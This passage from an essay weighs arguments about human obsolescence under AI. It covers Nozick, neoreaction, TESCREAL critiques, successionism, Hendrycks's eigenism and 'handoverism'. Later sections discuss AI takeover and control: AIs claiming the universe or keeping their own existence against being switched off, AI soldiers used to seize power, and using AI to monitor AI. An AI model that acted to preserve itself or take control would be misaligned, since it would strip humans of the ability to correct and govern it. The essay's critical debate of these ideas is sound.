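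Andreessen's claim that slowing AI down is a form of murder doesn't fit this theory well, because Nozick distinguishes failing to save someone from killing them. A libertarian can still object when officials stop a dying patient from buying a cure, since that interferes with a voluntary sale. But the patient's right to risk her own life does not include a right to risk her neighbours' lives. A minimal state would therefore have no power to restrict AI to protect jobs, but it might have a duty to do so to keep people safe.

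### Why some libertarians accept a minimum income

Nozick compared a tax on earnings to forced labour because a government that takes what a man earned in five hours has in effect made him work five hours for somebody else. This argument is much weaker when machines earn the income, because nobody worked for it. A tax on a robot company still takes property without consent, so Nozick could object to it, but he would need a different comparison.

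Many other defenders of markets never wanted a minimal state. Epstein notes that classical liberals allow the state to tax, take property for public use, manage common resources and limit monopoly. Hayek favoured a minimum income as protection against a risk common to all. In a small community, relatives and neighbours owe help to someone who can't earn. A large market society weakens those ties, so he thought it should provide a minimum income instead, outside the market and without fixing anyone's wage.

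The economist Milton Friedman gave a different reason in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). He thought that the sight of poverty distresses people and that they would gladly help to relieve it if everyone else did, but each is tempted to leave the cost to others. A tax solves this problem. His negative income tax would pay people a fraction of the amount by which their income fell short of a set level:

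payment = rate × (set level − income)

His figures at the time were a level of $600 and a rate of 50%, so a person with no income gets $300. Someone who earns $400 gets another $100 and has $500 altogether, so working still raises a person's income. This incentive would be of little use if human work were worth nothing. Everyone without property would then get the same $300, and the money would have to come from the owners of the machines.

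Matt Zwolinski concludes in his study of Spencer that Spencer was not necessarily opposed to social justice. Zwolinski also makes the argument for a basic income that best fits the proviso. He points out that property restricts the freedom of people who own nothing, since the police will remove them from other people's land, and a basic income can compensate them. He has also defended it as a rough remedy for past thefts that nobody can now trace, and as an improvement on a welfare system in which many officials supervise the poor.

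Hayek and Friedman assumed that most people could support themselves and would pay for the few who could not. Zwolinski's compensation argument doesn't depend on that assumption. It gets stronger as more people lose the ability to earn, because other people's property rights most restrict those who can't buy access to land or goods.

### Displacement without conquest

On Nozick's theory, then, machines may take every job, as long as the owners of natural resources meet the proviso. Machines may govern only people who agree to it, as clients might hire a machine to judge their disputes. Civilisation may also come to run without human help. But none of this lets anyone kill people who are no longer needed. People own themselves whether or not they are useful, so a hermit who sells nothing has the same right to life as Chamberlain.

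In libertarian theory, property doesn't pass to whoever would use it best. A company that wants a widow's cottage for a data centre has to meet her price, and if she won't sell, it has to build somewhere else, even if the data centre would do far more good than the cottage. The same rule would apply to a superintelligence, so conquest would be theft however intelligent the conqueror was.

Nozick considered the view that people may sacrifice animals for a greater total benefit but may never sacrifice one another, and asked whether visitors from another galaxy, as far above us as we are above animals, could then sacrifice us. His tentative account of rights suggests they could not, because it bases rights on a being's ability to shape its life according to some overall idea of how it wants to live. People would still have that ability after a more intelligent being arrived, so they would keep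 the rights that depend on it. Anyone who thinks a more capable being may override those rights needs a ranking of moral worth like Faggella's, which Nozick's principles of property and contract don't supply.

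## Elite rule and the charge that most people are expendable

Under Nozick's theory, a hermit keeps his rights even if nobody needs him. Some writers on technology have been less sure what a society owes to people it doesn't need. They think selection among human beings lets a capable few get further ahead of everyone else, with or without AI. Critics argue that this thinking treats most people as expendable and now influences the companies that build AI.

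### The cognitive elite

In *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), the American investment writer James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg, a former editor of *The Times*, predicted that computers would break governments' power to tax. They compared taxpayers to cows that a farmer keeps in a field for milking, and added, "Soon, the cows will have wings." They argued that a government or a striking union can extract money from a steelworks because it can't move, but a programmer who keeps her money in encrypted form can leave overnight. Governments would therefore have to compete for her as a customer.

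In *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg calculated that every $5,000 of annual tax costs a person $2.2 million over forty years, if he could have invested it at 10%. They expected the ablest people to notice this and move to avoid the tax. They called these people the "cognitive elite", a term from *The Bell Curve* (1994), Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray's book on intelligence and class. Everyone else would lose the welfare state that the elite's taxes had paid for, and Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected those left behind to turn to angry nationalism.

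Davidson and Rees-Mogg did not propose harming anyone. They thought the change would free talented people from racial prejudice and tax collectors, and would help able people in badly governed countries catch up. But they wrote for readers who hoped to be among the winners, and discussed the losers largely as a danger to those readers.

The welfare state has so far outlasted the prediction of its collapse in *The Sovereign Individual* (1997). Rich countries still collect about a third of their national output in tax, much as they did when the book came out. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, wrote in his preface to the 2020 edition that AI could work against the prediction by letting a government control a whole economy from the centre. The book's own theory supports him. It holds that who rules depends on how hard it is to attack and to defend, so if AI makes surveillance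 and force easier, taxpayers would lose the ability to escape the state that the book expected them to gain.

### Yarvin's Patchwork

Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer, is widely credited with founding neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement whose followers want states run like companies. From 2007 he blogged under the pen name Moldbug at *Unqualified Reservations*, where he treated politics as a branch of engineering. The editor of his archive describes the movement's aim as "secure, responsible, and effective government".

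His first post argued that violence comes from conflict plus uncertainty. If an unbreakable rule settled in advance who gets a wallet, the thief would have no reason to reach for it and the owner would have no reason to shoot. Such a rule could well stop the fighting, but it could assign the wallet to anyone, and a person who was assigned nothing would still go hungry.

In *Patchwork* (2008), Yarvin imagined a world of small sovereign companies. Shareholders who live elsewhere appoint a chief executive with a monarch's powers and can dismiss him, while cryptographic locks on the weapons keep the army obedient to the shareholders. Residents have no vote. According to a reader's review by The Weaver Reads, they are supposed to be protected because a company that treats residents badly gets a bad name and loses the productive ones. A company may expel anyone who contributes too little, and anyone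 may leave if another company will take them. A man with no saleable skill can't use that freedom to bargain, as a surgeon can, because no other company gains by admitting him.

Yarvin acknowledged the problem and asked what a company that owned San Francisco should do with residents who cost more than they bring in, whom he called wards. He suggested turning them into biodiesel for the city's buses, then wrote that he was joking and that the trouble with the idea was that nobody would want to live in a city that did this. He defined his real goal as "a humane alternative to genocide", which would remove unwanted people from society as mass murder does, but without the moral stigma. He proposed to "virtualize" the wards by keeping each one in permanent solitary confinement, in a sealed cell with a virtual-reality system that would provide a full life in an imaginary world. Wards might also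 do manual work by remote control.

Quoting the biodiesel line alone misrepresents Yarvin, because he rejects it in the next paragraph. The archive's editor also warns readers not to take everything he wrote literally. But even without the joke, he proposes locking people up for life because they are unprofitable. He says he would spare them because killing them would put off the paying residents. That reason would no longer apply if the company stopped needing residents, which could happen if AI did the work. The archive already lists "invincible robot armies" among Patchwork's attractions.

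Yarvin returned to the subject in 2013, in an essay titled "Sam Altman is not a blithering idiot". In *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, Boucher and McAvan (2026), two literary scholars at Deakin University in Australia, quote its passage about unskilled labourers whom industry has made obsolete but whom "we are politically unwilling to kill and sell as organ meat". They conclude that Yarvin dismisses much of the human species as useful only for its organs. They are right to find the wording chilling, since it treats the objection to killing people as a political one. But in the passage Yarvin proposes restricting technology so that employers need unskilled labourers again. He was trying to prevent human obsolescence in work, by a method that any accelerationist would oppose.

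### Land and Thiel

Nick Land gave neoreaction its other name in "The Dark Enlightenment" (2012), a long essay that builds on Yarvin. Land argued that democracy rewards politicians for looting the productive to buy votes, and teaches voters to consume now and leave later generations worse off. He wanted to replace "voice", the right to a say in government, with "exit", the right to leave, as a customer would. Exit would be a weak protection for Yarvin's wards, because it helps only people whom somebody else wants.

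The essay ends with biology. Land looks ahead to a "bionic horizon", the point at which a population can no longer be told apart from its technology, and takes up the biologist John H. Campbell's idea that small groups might direct their own evolution and leave the rest of the species behind. This ending fits oddly with Land's theory of capital, in which no humans prevail. If capital discards its human hosts, it would discard an enhanced minority too, even if it did so last.

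Land quoted Thiel as evidence that libertarians were losing faith in elections. In "The Education of a Libertarian" (2009), Thiel wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." He hoped to escape politics through cyberspace, outer space or settlements at sea. He later added that he did not think any class of people should lose the right to vote.

In June 2025 Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* suggested that Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated, and Douthat remarked on how long he was taking. Thiel answered that the question contained many others. Douthat then asked directly whether the human race should survive, and Thiel said "Yes", adding that he would also like people to solve their problems radically. He described the transhumanist ideal of turning the natural body into an immortal one, and complained that it did not go far enough because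 Christianity also asks for a change of soul.

Thiel probably paused because he was unsure whether "the human race" includes people with transformed bodies, which he began talking about as soon as he had answered, though many people have taken the pause as a confession. In the same interview he guessed that AI would matter about as much as the internet did in the late 1990s, which someone who expected machines to inherit the Earth would be unlikely to say. It is still fair to find the pause disturbing in a man with so much money and political influence, even though he did say yes.

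### Harari's "useless class"

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari is often quoted alongside these writers, but he meant his prediction as a warning. In *Homo Deus*, published in English in 2016, he wrote that algorithms might create a "useless class" of people who are unemployable as well as unemployed. Wealth and power might then become concentrated among the few who owned the algorithms.

In a speech at Davos in January 2020, Harari said that by "useless" he meant useless to the economic and political system, not to friends and family. Clips of his remarks have since circulated online as if he were revealing a plan to get rid of such people. In *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018), he argued that governments should protect people even where they can't protect jobs, and discussed doing so through a basic income and free public services. He predicts that many people will become obsolete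 as workers, and fears that they will then have no influence over those who govern them. Nothing in this recommends the outcome, but "useless" is a reckless word to choose because others might use it in earnest.

### Where the critics think these ideas came from

In "The Californian Ideology" (1995), the British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron described how Silicon Valley had combined the hippies' love of personal freedom with businessmen's love of free markets. Faith in technology held the two together, because people who expected computers to free everyone did not have to choose between left and right. Barbrook and Cameron pointed out that Californians who scorned government owed it a great deal, since public money had paid for the early internet, the universities and much of the electronics industry.

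They also compared these entrepreneurs to Thomas Jefferson, who wrote about liberty while he owned slaves. They argued that the new Jeffersonians dreamed of a future with "cyborg masters and robot slaves" and forgot that people have to invent, build and maintain the robots. That last point is weaker in 2026, when AI writes most of the code at one leading AI company, though people still build the data centres and mine the copper.

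In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, and Émile Torres argue that seven movements grew out of twentieth-century eugenics and share its habit of ranking people, especially by intelligence. They group the movements under the acronym TESCREAL. Transhumanists and extropians want to enhance human beings with technology. Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to transform everything, and cosmists want intelligence to spread through the universe and remake it. Rationalists, a community around websites such as LessWrong, try to reason better. Supporters of effective altruism (EA) try to do as much good as possible with limited money, and longtermists give great weight to people who might live in the far future.

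Critics who trace transhumanism to eugenics have good evidence for part of their case. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. But an idea with disreputable origins can still be sound. R. A. Fisher, whose theorem Guillaume Verdon borrowed for e/acc, was a committed eugenicist, and biologists rightly still use his statistics. An idea's eugenic origins become a real objection when the ranking of human worth has survived, as it plainly has in some of Yarvin's writing. A transhumanist who wants a cure for deafness to be available to everyone who chooses it has dropped the part of eugenics that made it monstrous.

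Many people placed in the bundle also object to the grouping. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist, despite supposedly being great friends with them. Ozy Brennan, writing in the magazine *Asterisk*, complained that Gebru and Torres treat separate philosophies as one movement and take thought experiments out of context. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, who work in a left-wing transhumanist tradition, called the concept a conspiracy theory.

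In Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres answers the charge of lumping together effective accelerationism (e/acc) and effective altruism (EA). On a map of ideologies five feet across, Torres writes, the two would be about an inch apart, and the study of AI's present harms would be three feet away. Torres calls their quarrel a "family dispute" because both camps want civilisation to expand into space and would accept digital descendants. Torres concedes that EA is a diverse movement, much of it concerned with poverty and farm animals, and that longtermists want governments to regulate AI while accelerationists don't.

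Verdon and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Rationalist community who wants a ban on building superintelligence, may well have nearly the same hopes for the distant future. But they disagree sharply about what the law should be next year, and if Yudkowsky is right about the danger, everyone's life depends on how that disagreement is settled. It is also strange to accuse effective altruists in general of treating the poor as expendable when many of them give a tenth of their income to buy mosquito nets for strangers.

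Neoreaction is even harder to fit in. Cave Complex's *Patchwork, A Reader* collects Yarvin's proposal with Thiel's essay, several pieces by Land and an essay by the Rationalist blogger Scott Alexander. Inclusion in the book doesn't make Alexander a neoreactionary. He published a long rebuttal of neoreaction in 2013, and in Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out* he accuses the later Yarvin of excusing a real strongman who has adopted none of Patchwork's safeguards. He calls the old design great "at least as speculative fiction", which doesn't mean he wants to live under it.

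### Do they reason alike?

Boucher and McAvan go beyond ancestry and argue that a common logic makes present people negligible. They compare two numbers. About 10^10 people will probably be alive in the middle of this century, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that a civilisation spread across the universe might hold 10^58 digital lives. Dividing the first by the second gives

10^10 / 10^58 = 1 / 10^48

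They write that everyone now alive would count for about as much as one drop of water in the oceans of as many Earths as there are grains of sand on ours. They call the implications "genocidal".

The division is correct, but it doesn't by itself justify killing anyone. The future lives depend on present people surviving long enough to bring them about, which is why longtermists put so much effort into preventing extinction. The argument becomes dangerous when someone multiplies those future lives by probabilities. Raising the chance of that future by one part in 10^48 adds 10^10 expected lives, about as many as are alive today. A planner who cared only about expected totals could therefore sacrifice a billion people for an improvement in the odds far too small to measure.

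This objection is serious, and Bostrom has published similar calculations to argue for reducing existential risk. Longtermists usually reply that some acts are wrong whatever the total. William MacAskill, who helped found EA, warns in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) against violating people's rights for the sake of a better long-run outcome. Boucher and McAvan's charge therefore applies only to longtermists who treat this principle as a rule of thumb and would drop it when the numbers get big enough.

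The utilitarian argument also differs from Yarvin's. Yarvin values residents by what they earn for the company, while a utilitarian considers how well each life goes. A happy pauper would therefore be worth nothing to Yarvin's shareholders but would count as much as anyone else to a utilitarian. Either method could lead to sacrificing people, but the two need separate rebuttals. Spencer's argument from selection was closer to the utilitarian one, because he thought weeding out the unfit would make later generations happier.

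Boucher and McAvan also find a pattern in what the AI industry reads. Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have all praised the Culture novels of Iain M. Banks, a Scottish socialist, and Dario Amodei cites them in an essay on AI's benefits. In these books, superintelligent Minds run a rich and tolerant society, and Banks described its humans as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". A secret service called Special Circumstances does the society's dirty work abroad. Boucher and McAvan argue that the novels show billionaires evil being done for good ends, and so give them an excuse for the upheaval that AI may cause on the way to abundance.

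Boucher and McAvan argue persuasively that Banks makes obsolescence look attractive. His humans aren't needed for work, government or the continuation of civilisation, and most of them enjoy their lives. But the Minds keep them anyway, so a fan of the Culture is imagining a society that keeps people it doesn't need. Boucher and McAvan acknowledge that fiction doesn't determine what the industry does. The name of Musk's private company, Excession, is too little evidence for their inference that he sees himself as a superior intellect who manipulates machines and politicians for a goal only he can see.

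### Whom the ideas serve

Some critics care more about what these people stand to gain than about what they believe. The journalist Gil Durán, a former aide to Californian politicians, argues in his newsletter *The Nerd Reich* that a group of tech investors wants to replace democratic government with territories that they control. In 2024 he reported on a podcast in which the investor Balaji Srinivasan imagined "Grays", the allies of the tech industry, taking over parts of San Francisco, winning over the police with banquets and keeping their progressive opponents out. This plan would exclude people for their politics rather than their usefulness, and it has little to do with AI, but it shows that Yarvin isn't alone in wanting cities to have owners.

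Cohen (2025), writing in the *Fordham Law Review*, explains how such power can arise without any ideology. The founders of tech companies have used corporate law inventively, and their platforms now supply services that millions or billions of people can't avoid. Meta's share structure, for example, gives Zuckerberg most of the votes although he owns only a small part of the company. Cohen argues that nobody has ever made these owners accept more accountability in return for greater scale.

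A May 2026 article in CounterPunch applies the point to AI and denies that the industry is a product of the free market. Citing a Brookings report, it puts the US government's committed spending on AI at $7.2 billion, up 966% from 2024, nearly all of it through the Pentagon. Barbrook and Cameron's complaint about the early internet applies again. Libertarians should find it the most awkward complaint here, because a company partly funded by taxes can't defend everything it owns as the result of voluntary exchange.

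In a 2023 essay that Willison quotes, Naomi Klein argued on workers' behalf that under capitalism, people whose jobs machines can do will not become philosophers and artists. They will be "staring into the abyss", with actual artists among the first. Writing from the owner's side, Sam Altman had made a similar prediction in a 2021 essay quoted by ayjay (2025). He expected power to shift further from labour to capital, and most people to end up worse off if public policy didn't adapt. He proposed taxing large companies and land to pay every adult.

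An owner's stake in an idea doesn't prove that the idea is false or that he is insincere. Andreessen would profit from lighter regulation whether or not he is right about AI. People's actions when their beliefs and interests conflict are a better test of sincerity. Altman's tax would cost companies like his a great deal, so spending money and political favours to get it passed would be good evidence that he is sincere, whereas writing an essay about it costs him nothing. The critics' argument from interest is therefore strongest as an explanation of why some ideas get funding and attention, and as a reason to check those ideas more carefully.

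### Harm that has already happened

In *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres also argue that systems meant to do everything can't be tested properly, because nobody has said what they are for. They add that talk of a distant apocalypse distracts from the people AI is hurting now. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, compares the hope of a digital paradise to Christian ideas about the end of the world, and asks who will be saved. He points to face-recognition programs that misidentify Black and brown people, predictive policing that feeds cycles of imprisonment, and hiring software that rejects disabled applicants. If these are the stepping stones to superintelligence, he writes, it isn't hard to imagine which lives its makers will deem expendable.

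In 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. In January 2020 the Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family, because a facial recognition program had wrongly matched his driving-licence photo to a shoplifter.

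These harms deserve a remedy whatever anyone believes about the far future. But they are poor evidence that an ideology caused them. A police force can buy a bad program simply because it is cheap and the salesman was convincing. To connect Williams's arrest to TESCREAL, a critic would have to show that the people who built or bought the program were acting on those beliefs. Thelot doesn't try to, and he is guessing about the future when he moves from biased software to expendable lives.

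The evidence on jobs is weaker. Boucher and McAvan mention projections of 30–40% white-collar unemployment, but the 2023 study they cite measures how exposed occupations are to language models and doesn't forecast job losses. Boucher and McAvan doubt that AI will permanently replace mental work, and expect it to make such work cheaper. On that view, people would still be needed but would earn less, so they would be exploited rather than obsolete.

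### The elite under its own standard

If people matter only as far as they are useful, Davidson and Rees-Mogg's programmer is worth courting because few others can do what she does. Once an AI writes better software for a few dollars a day, she has no more bargaining power than the steelworker had. By the same reasoning, shareholders should dismiss Yarvin's chief executive as soon as a machine can run the city more profitably. He would then become a ward himself, subject to the treatment Yarvin proposes for wards.

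The shareholders rule because they own the company and hold the keys to its weapons, and nobody asks them to be useful. Defending their position on these grounds abandons the argument from ability. If an heir may keep his shares even when cleverer beings could use them better, then people can have rights that don't depend on what they contribute. The heir would need a reason why his shares deserve this protection and a ward's liberty doesn't.

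The other way to avoid becoming expendable is enhancement, which explains part of the appeal of Land's bionic horizon and Musk's brain implants. It would work only as long as enhanced people kept up with machines, which aren't limited by a human brain. Anyone who fell a year behind or couldn't afford an operation would become as expendable as the people he had been willing to abandon.

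## The case for keeping humanity, with or without humans in charge

If people are entitled to keep their lives and freedom after nobody needs them, the reason can't be what they contribute. Rudolf Laine, who writes the blog No Set Gauge, looked for another reason in a 2026 series of essays against successionism. He distinguishes two forms of it. "Control successionism" is the view that human judgement should no longer guide the future. "Experiential successionism" is the view that a universe containing only AIs, with no people or animals left to experience anything, could be as good as ours or better. A person can hold either view without the other. People might live pleasantly under machine rule forever, or a human parliament might vote to leave the stars to digital minds.

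Laine accepts milder forms of control successionism. Governments now have to work through many fallible officials, and he thinks AIs that nobody could bribe might make better governments possible. He is unsure whether a human should stay at the top. A human leader might notice that the system was pursuing a target that no longer matched what people wanted, but human leaders have a mixed record. He firmly rejects only the idea that people should make no choices, even about their own lives.

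### A better forest

Laine explains his worry about replacement with a parable. A woman is enjoying a walk in a forest when a stranger offers to replace the forest with plastic plants that are greener and drones that have more of whatever she likes about birds. When she says she prefers real plants, he asks what exactly she likes about them. She says they grow, smell nice, rustle in the wind and have insects living in them, and he promises more of each. She can't list everything she values, so a forest built from her list might leave out something important. Laine thinks happiness, love and meaning are even harder to specify. He also wouldn't be reassured if people grew to like the replacement, because someone forced to take fentanyl for long enough would go on choosing it.

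One reader objected that plastic made the stranger's case too easy to dismiss. The reader imagined redwoods with natural handholds, walkways between the treetops, glowing mushrooms to light the paths at night, no ticks, and bears that never attack anyone. Existing forests are already damaged. Loggers have cut 96% of the old-growth redwoods on America's West Coast, and an invasive fungus has almost wiped out the American chestnut. Anyone who regrets those losses believes some forests are better than others.

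The reader is right that a better forest is possible, but its handholds and the mushrooms that light the way are there for human walkers. This forest is better by the standards of people who will go on using it, whereas experiential succession would remove those people.

The same reader gave a better example, in which someone fifty years from now might know an AI so compassionate and poetic that they would rather have it as a descendant than have biological children. That preference comes from ordinary affection, not from a theory about the value of the universe. It would be a good reason for that person to leave the AI their house, but it gives the neighbours' children no reason to accept being replaced.

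### Turning one value up to the maximum

Some successionists say that they ultimately value complexity, and that people matter because they are complex. Laine asks them to define complexity and then imagine a universe with as much of it as possible. A standard measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. A short program can print "01" a million times, but printing a million random digits usually requires a program about as long as the digits themselves. The most complex universe by this measure would be random noise.

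Entropy is no better as a goal, because it is highest when matter has spread out into a uniform gas. Negentropy measures how far something falls short of that state, so it is highest when everything is frozen at absolute zero. Laine suspects that "intelligence" seems a better goal only because nobody can define it precisely enough to find its absurd maximum. He makes a similar complaint about Faggella's *potentia*. A reader defended that word as a name for the open-ended growth of living things, which respects individuals and isn't a quantity that anyone should maximise.

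The test works well against handing the future to whatever scores highest on a single measure. It works equally well against some human-centred theories, since a government that maximised pleasure might keep everyone in bed on a drip. So it is an argument against maximising one thing, whoever runs the world. The test doesn't apply to someone who prefers an AI heir out of affection, because that person isn't maximising anything.

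Laine also has a more general reason to distrust abstract arguments for replacement. He thinks moral theories ultimately rest on ordinary experiences of things going well or badly for someone, so if a brilliant new theory recommends feeding orphans to alligators, he concludes that the theory is wrong. He acknowledges that abstraction has done a great deal of good by helping people extend their concern to women, other races and animals. But he objects that successionists use this widening of concern to justify getting rid of the beings it already includes.

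### A claim that needs no proof of merit

Laine proposes that people may protect themselves and keep their part of the universe without first proving that they are the best use of it, and that they need no justification for their goals beyond having them. On this view, they and their descendants may keep living and holding power even if someone shows that another arrangement would be better.

Most people already accept something like this about houses. An owner who refuses to sell her home to make way for a data centre doesn't have to show that the home does more good than the data centre would.

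A reader asked why AIs couldn't claim the whole universe on the same grounds. If everyone may pursue their own goals without justifying them, researchers may build powerful AI because they want to, and the AI may then take over for the same reason. The reader concluded that Laine's principle amounts to "might makes right" and favours humans only because they currently have the might.

This objection treats a right to keep things as a right to take them. The widow's right to refuse to sell her house doesn't entitle her to seize the one next door. If AIs had the same right, it would protect what they already held, but it wouldn't entitle them to conquer anyone. What they held might include their own continued existence, which would be a problem for anyone who wants to be free to switch them off.

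The reader also pointed out that people could gradually lose their influence without anyone violating their property rights. Laine's principle can't prevent that, because a right to keep what you own doesn't guarantee that it will still be worth much. The principle also doesn't settle who should get the stars, which nobody owns yet.

Other readers asked who counts as "us". One felt no more attached to the humans of ten thousand years from now than to the AIs of that time, because both would be strangers with unfamiliar values. Laine's principle is most convincing for people now alive and the children they hope to have, and it weakens for more distant generations. Another reader asked what would follow if keeping humans in control caused enormous suffering among AIs. Laine agrees that people may mistreat AIs that can feel. That risk is a good reason to limit what humans may do to AIs, but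 someone can accept those limits without wanting humans to disappear.

### Hendrycks's eigenism

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has also tried to explain why people shouldn't accept replacement, but with an equation. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, starts from the puzzle of what an AI should care about when engineers can copy, pause or merge it. He treats a self as a pattern of memories, values and relationships that other beings can carry to some degree. A rational agent with pattern *u* should then want to make this sum as large as possible:

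*S* = Σ *c*(*i*) × *w*(*i*)

Here *w*(*i*) is the wellbeing of being *i*, and *c*(*i*) is its connectedness, meaning how much of the agent's pattern that being carries. An egoist gives himself a connectedness of 1 and everyone else 0, while a utilitarian gives everyone the same value. Hendrycks wants something in between, so that a parent may save her own child before two strangers without being selfish or irrational.

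He calculates connectedness with the Shapley value, a rule for sharing out credit that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1951. Each member's share is the average of what they add when they join the group, taken over every possible order of arrival. For example, suppose a village has one midwife and two bakers who make identical bread. Midwifery is worth 1, bread is worth 1, and a second baker adds nothing.

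| Order of arrival | Midwife adds | Baker A adds | Baker B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midwife, A, B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Midwife, B, A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, midwife, B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, midwife, A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, B, midwife | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, A, midwife | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Hendrycks applies the rule to information and divides by the total, so the shares add up to 1. If these skills were the village's whole pattern, the midwife's connectedness would be 0.5 and each baker's would be 0.25.

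Dividing the credit this way lets Hendrycks answer an argument for replacing humanity. He imagines a billion people with joyful lives and a hundred trillion AIs whose lives are barely worth living. If each person has a wellbeing of 10 and each AI 0.1, the people's total is 10 billion and the AIs' is 10 trillion, so a utilitarian who adds up wellbeing should prefer the AIs.

Now suppose the AIs share only 20% of the human community's pattern, the generic part that everyone has. They must divide that 20% among themselves, however many there are. If they replaced the people, the community's sum would fall from 10 to 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02. Even adding them alongside the people would lower it to about 8, because they would take nearly all the credit for the generic part from the people, who are happier.

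Hendrycks says "Shapley prevents replacement", but the rule only prevents AIs from justifying replacement by being more numerous. It doesn't limit how happy each AI can be. If the AIs in this example had a wellbeing of 60, replacing everyone would raise the sum from 10 to 12. He asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a computer that feels bliss thousands of times more intense than any human pleasure. He says no, because the computer has no connection to the city. But a computer with even a thousandth of the city's pattern could justify the sale if its bliss was intense enough. He can avoid this by leaving generic traits out of the pattern, as he expects stable value systems to do. But an AI trained on human books would still share many traits that aren't generic.

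### Does weighting by contribution concede the point?

Critics of Yarvin and the cognitive elite object to the idea that a person's value depends on what they contribute. Hendrycks comes close to this idea in writing that individuals carry the most moral weight for a community when they "bring something irreplaceable to the group".

If all three villagers have a wellbeing of 10, the sum is 10. If the midwife dies, it falls to 5. If Baker A dies, Baker B gets all the credit for the bread, and the sum is still 10. Hendrycks welcomes this result for identical copies of an AI, and compares deleting the spares to shredding all but one of the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*, but the result is alarming when applied to bakers. If Baker A is unhappy, with a wellbeing of 4, the sum starts at 8.5 and her death raises it to 10.

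Real people are never as interchangeable as the bakers, since each has memories that nobody else has. But the mayor is supposed to protect the city's pattern, meaning things like shared laws, trust and local history, and a hermit's private memories may not be part of it. The mayor would give very little weight to the hermit, whose rights Nozick's theory protects.

Hendrycks estimates one typical person's connections at 0.093 for a spouse, 0.070 for a sentient AI companion, 0.0038 for the family dog and 0.0049 for all 7.8 billion foreign strangers together. The dog therefore counts for more than three-quarters as much as all those strangers. He presents these figures as illustrations, and adds that people have much stronger reasons not to harm strangers than to help them, mostly because of the value of living in a society that punishes cruelty. He also offers an optional version of the formula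 that makes it almost impossible to justify sacrificing someone, but it most strongly protects people who are hard to replace.

Hendrycks's view is still much more humane than Yarvin's. He counts shared history and relationships as contributions, along with useful work, and he doesn't count earnings. Yarvin's company would lock up a resident who cost too much, whereas Hendrycks's planner would try to reconnect a lonely person with others. But Hendrycks also expects future communities to decide whom to preserve, or even bring back from the dead, according to their "continuation standing", a record of how well they have served others. People with poor records could regain their standing, but only by earning it.

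Hendrycks can't easily fix this by dropping the penalty for being like others. The penalty makes Baker A expendable, but it also keeps the hundred trillion AIs from outweighing humans by number. Without it, both bakers would count in full, but so would each AI. A critic of expendability would do better to start from rights, as Nozick did, or from something like Laine's claim, because neither depends on how many other people make the same bread.

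Hendrycks's advice to AI developers depends on the same arithmetic. He wants each AI to build up a private history with particular people, which he calls identity engineering, so that losing them would mean losing part of itself. He thinks a single model that treats hundreds of millions of users alike is dangerous because it is close to none of them. But an AI that remembers everything it did with its companion keeps those memories after the companion dies, and they then count entirely toward the AI. By the formula, it mainly loses what only the companion remembered, along with a spare copy of the rest, so affection that didn't depend on information would protect the companion better.

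### Handoverism

In late 2026, people in AI safety argued about handoverism, the view that aligned AIs should be put in control to serve human interests. Scott Alexander, who finds this view plausible, complained that critics were lumping it together with successionism. Successionists would let AIs override human interests, and Alexander thinks the whole purpose of AI safety is to prevent that.

Alexander argues that handoverism sounds sinister only to people who think of the state as the highest expression of a nation. He sees it as a service provider that supplies order, coordination and help for the poor. He says cities would let robots collect the rubbish if they did it more safely than people, and he sees no reason to treat lawmakers differently. Like Yarvin, he would run states like businesses, but to serve their residents rather than shareholders.

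Alexander's mildest proposal is to make AI soldiers loyal to democracy itself. A president who wants to become a dictator today needs workers to keep the economy going and soldiers to obey him, and both may refuse. AI could replace both, and whoever commands the AI soldiers could then seize power. Requiring several officials to approve each order would not prevent this, because they could plot together. Alexander's proposal is already a handover to AIs, because the constitution would ultimately depend on what they valued.

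In a bolder proposal, Alexander asks whether you would vote for an honest and perfectly aligned AI for president if its policies were closer to yours than those of any ordinary politician running against it. In another, everyone trains an AI on their own political views and sends it to negotiate and vote on their behalf, but can still overrule it.

Government is more dangerous than the comparison with rubbish collection suggests, because a city can dismiss a bad contractor, but a government commands the police who would enforce its own dismissal. The proposal about the army is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on that comparison. If Alexander is right about AI soldiers, we have to trust either their values or whoever gives them orders. But he has to assume that engineers can give an army the right values and verify that they have succeeded.

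Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the leading companies are heading towards handing control to AI, whether they admit it or not. He says the other proposed plans are either worse or too unstable to last, and the only exception he knows of is not building superintelligence. He accuses company leaders of talking about democracy without explaining how people would stay in charge of something much smarter than they are.

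Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, has tried to describe a third way. He would use AI to monitor AI, and keep trustworthy systems far enough ahead that untrustworthy ones never become able to endanger the world. He also thinks that people would quickly lose control on the present course. Mowshowitz praised the attempt, but pointed out that it would require limiting the speed of progress and that Barak had no good way to set the limit. So Barak's plan answers Mowshowitz only if governments or companies can agree to slow down.

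### What the laboratory leaders say

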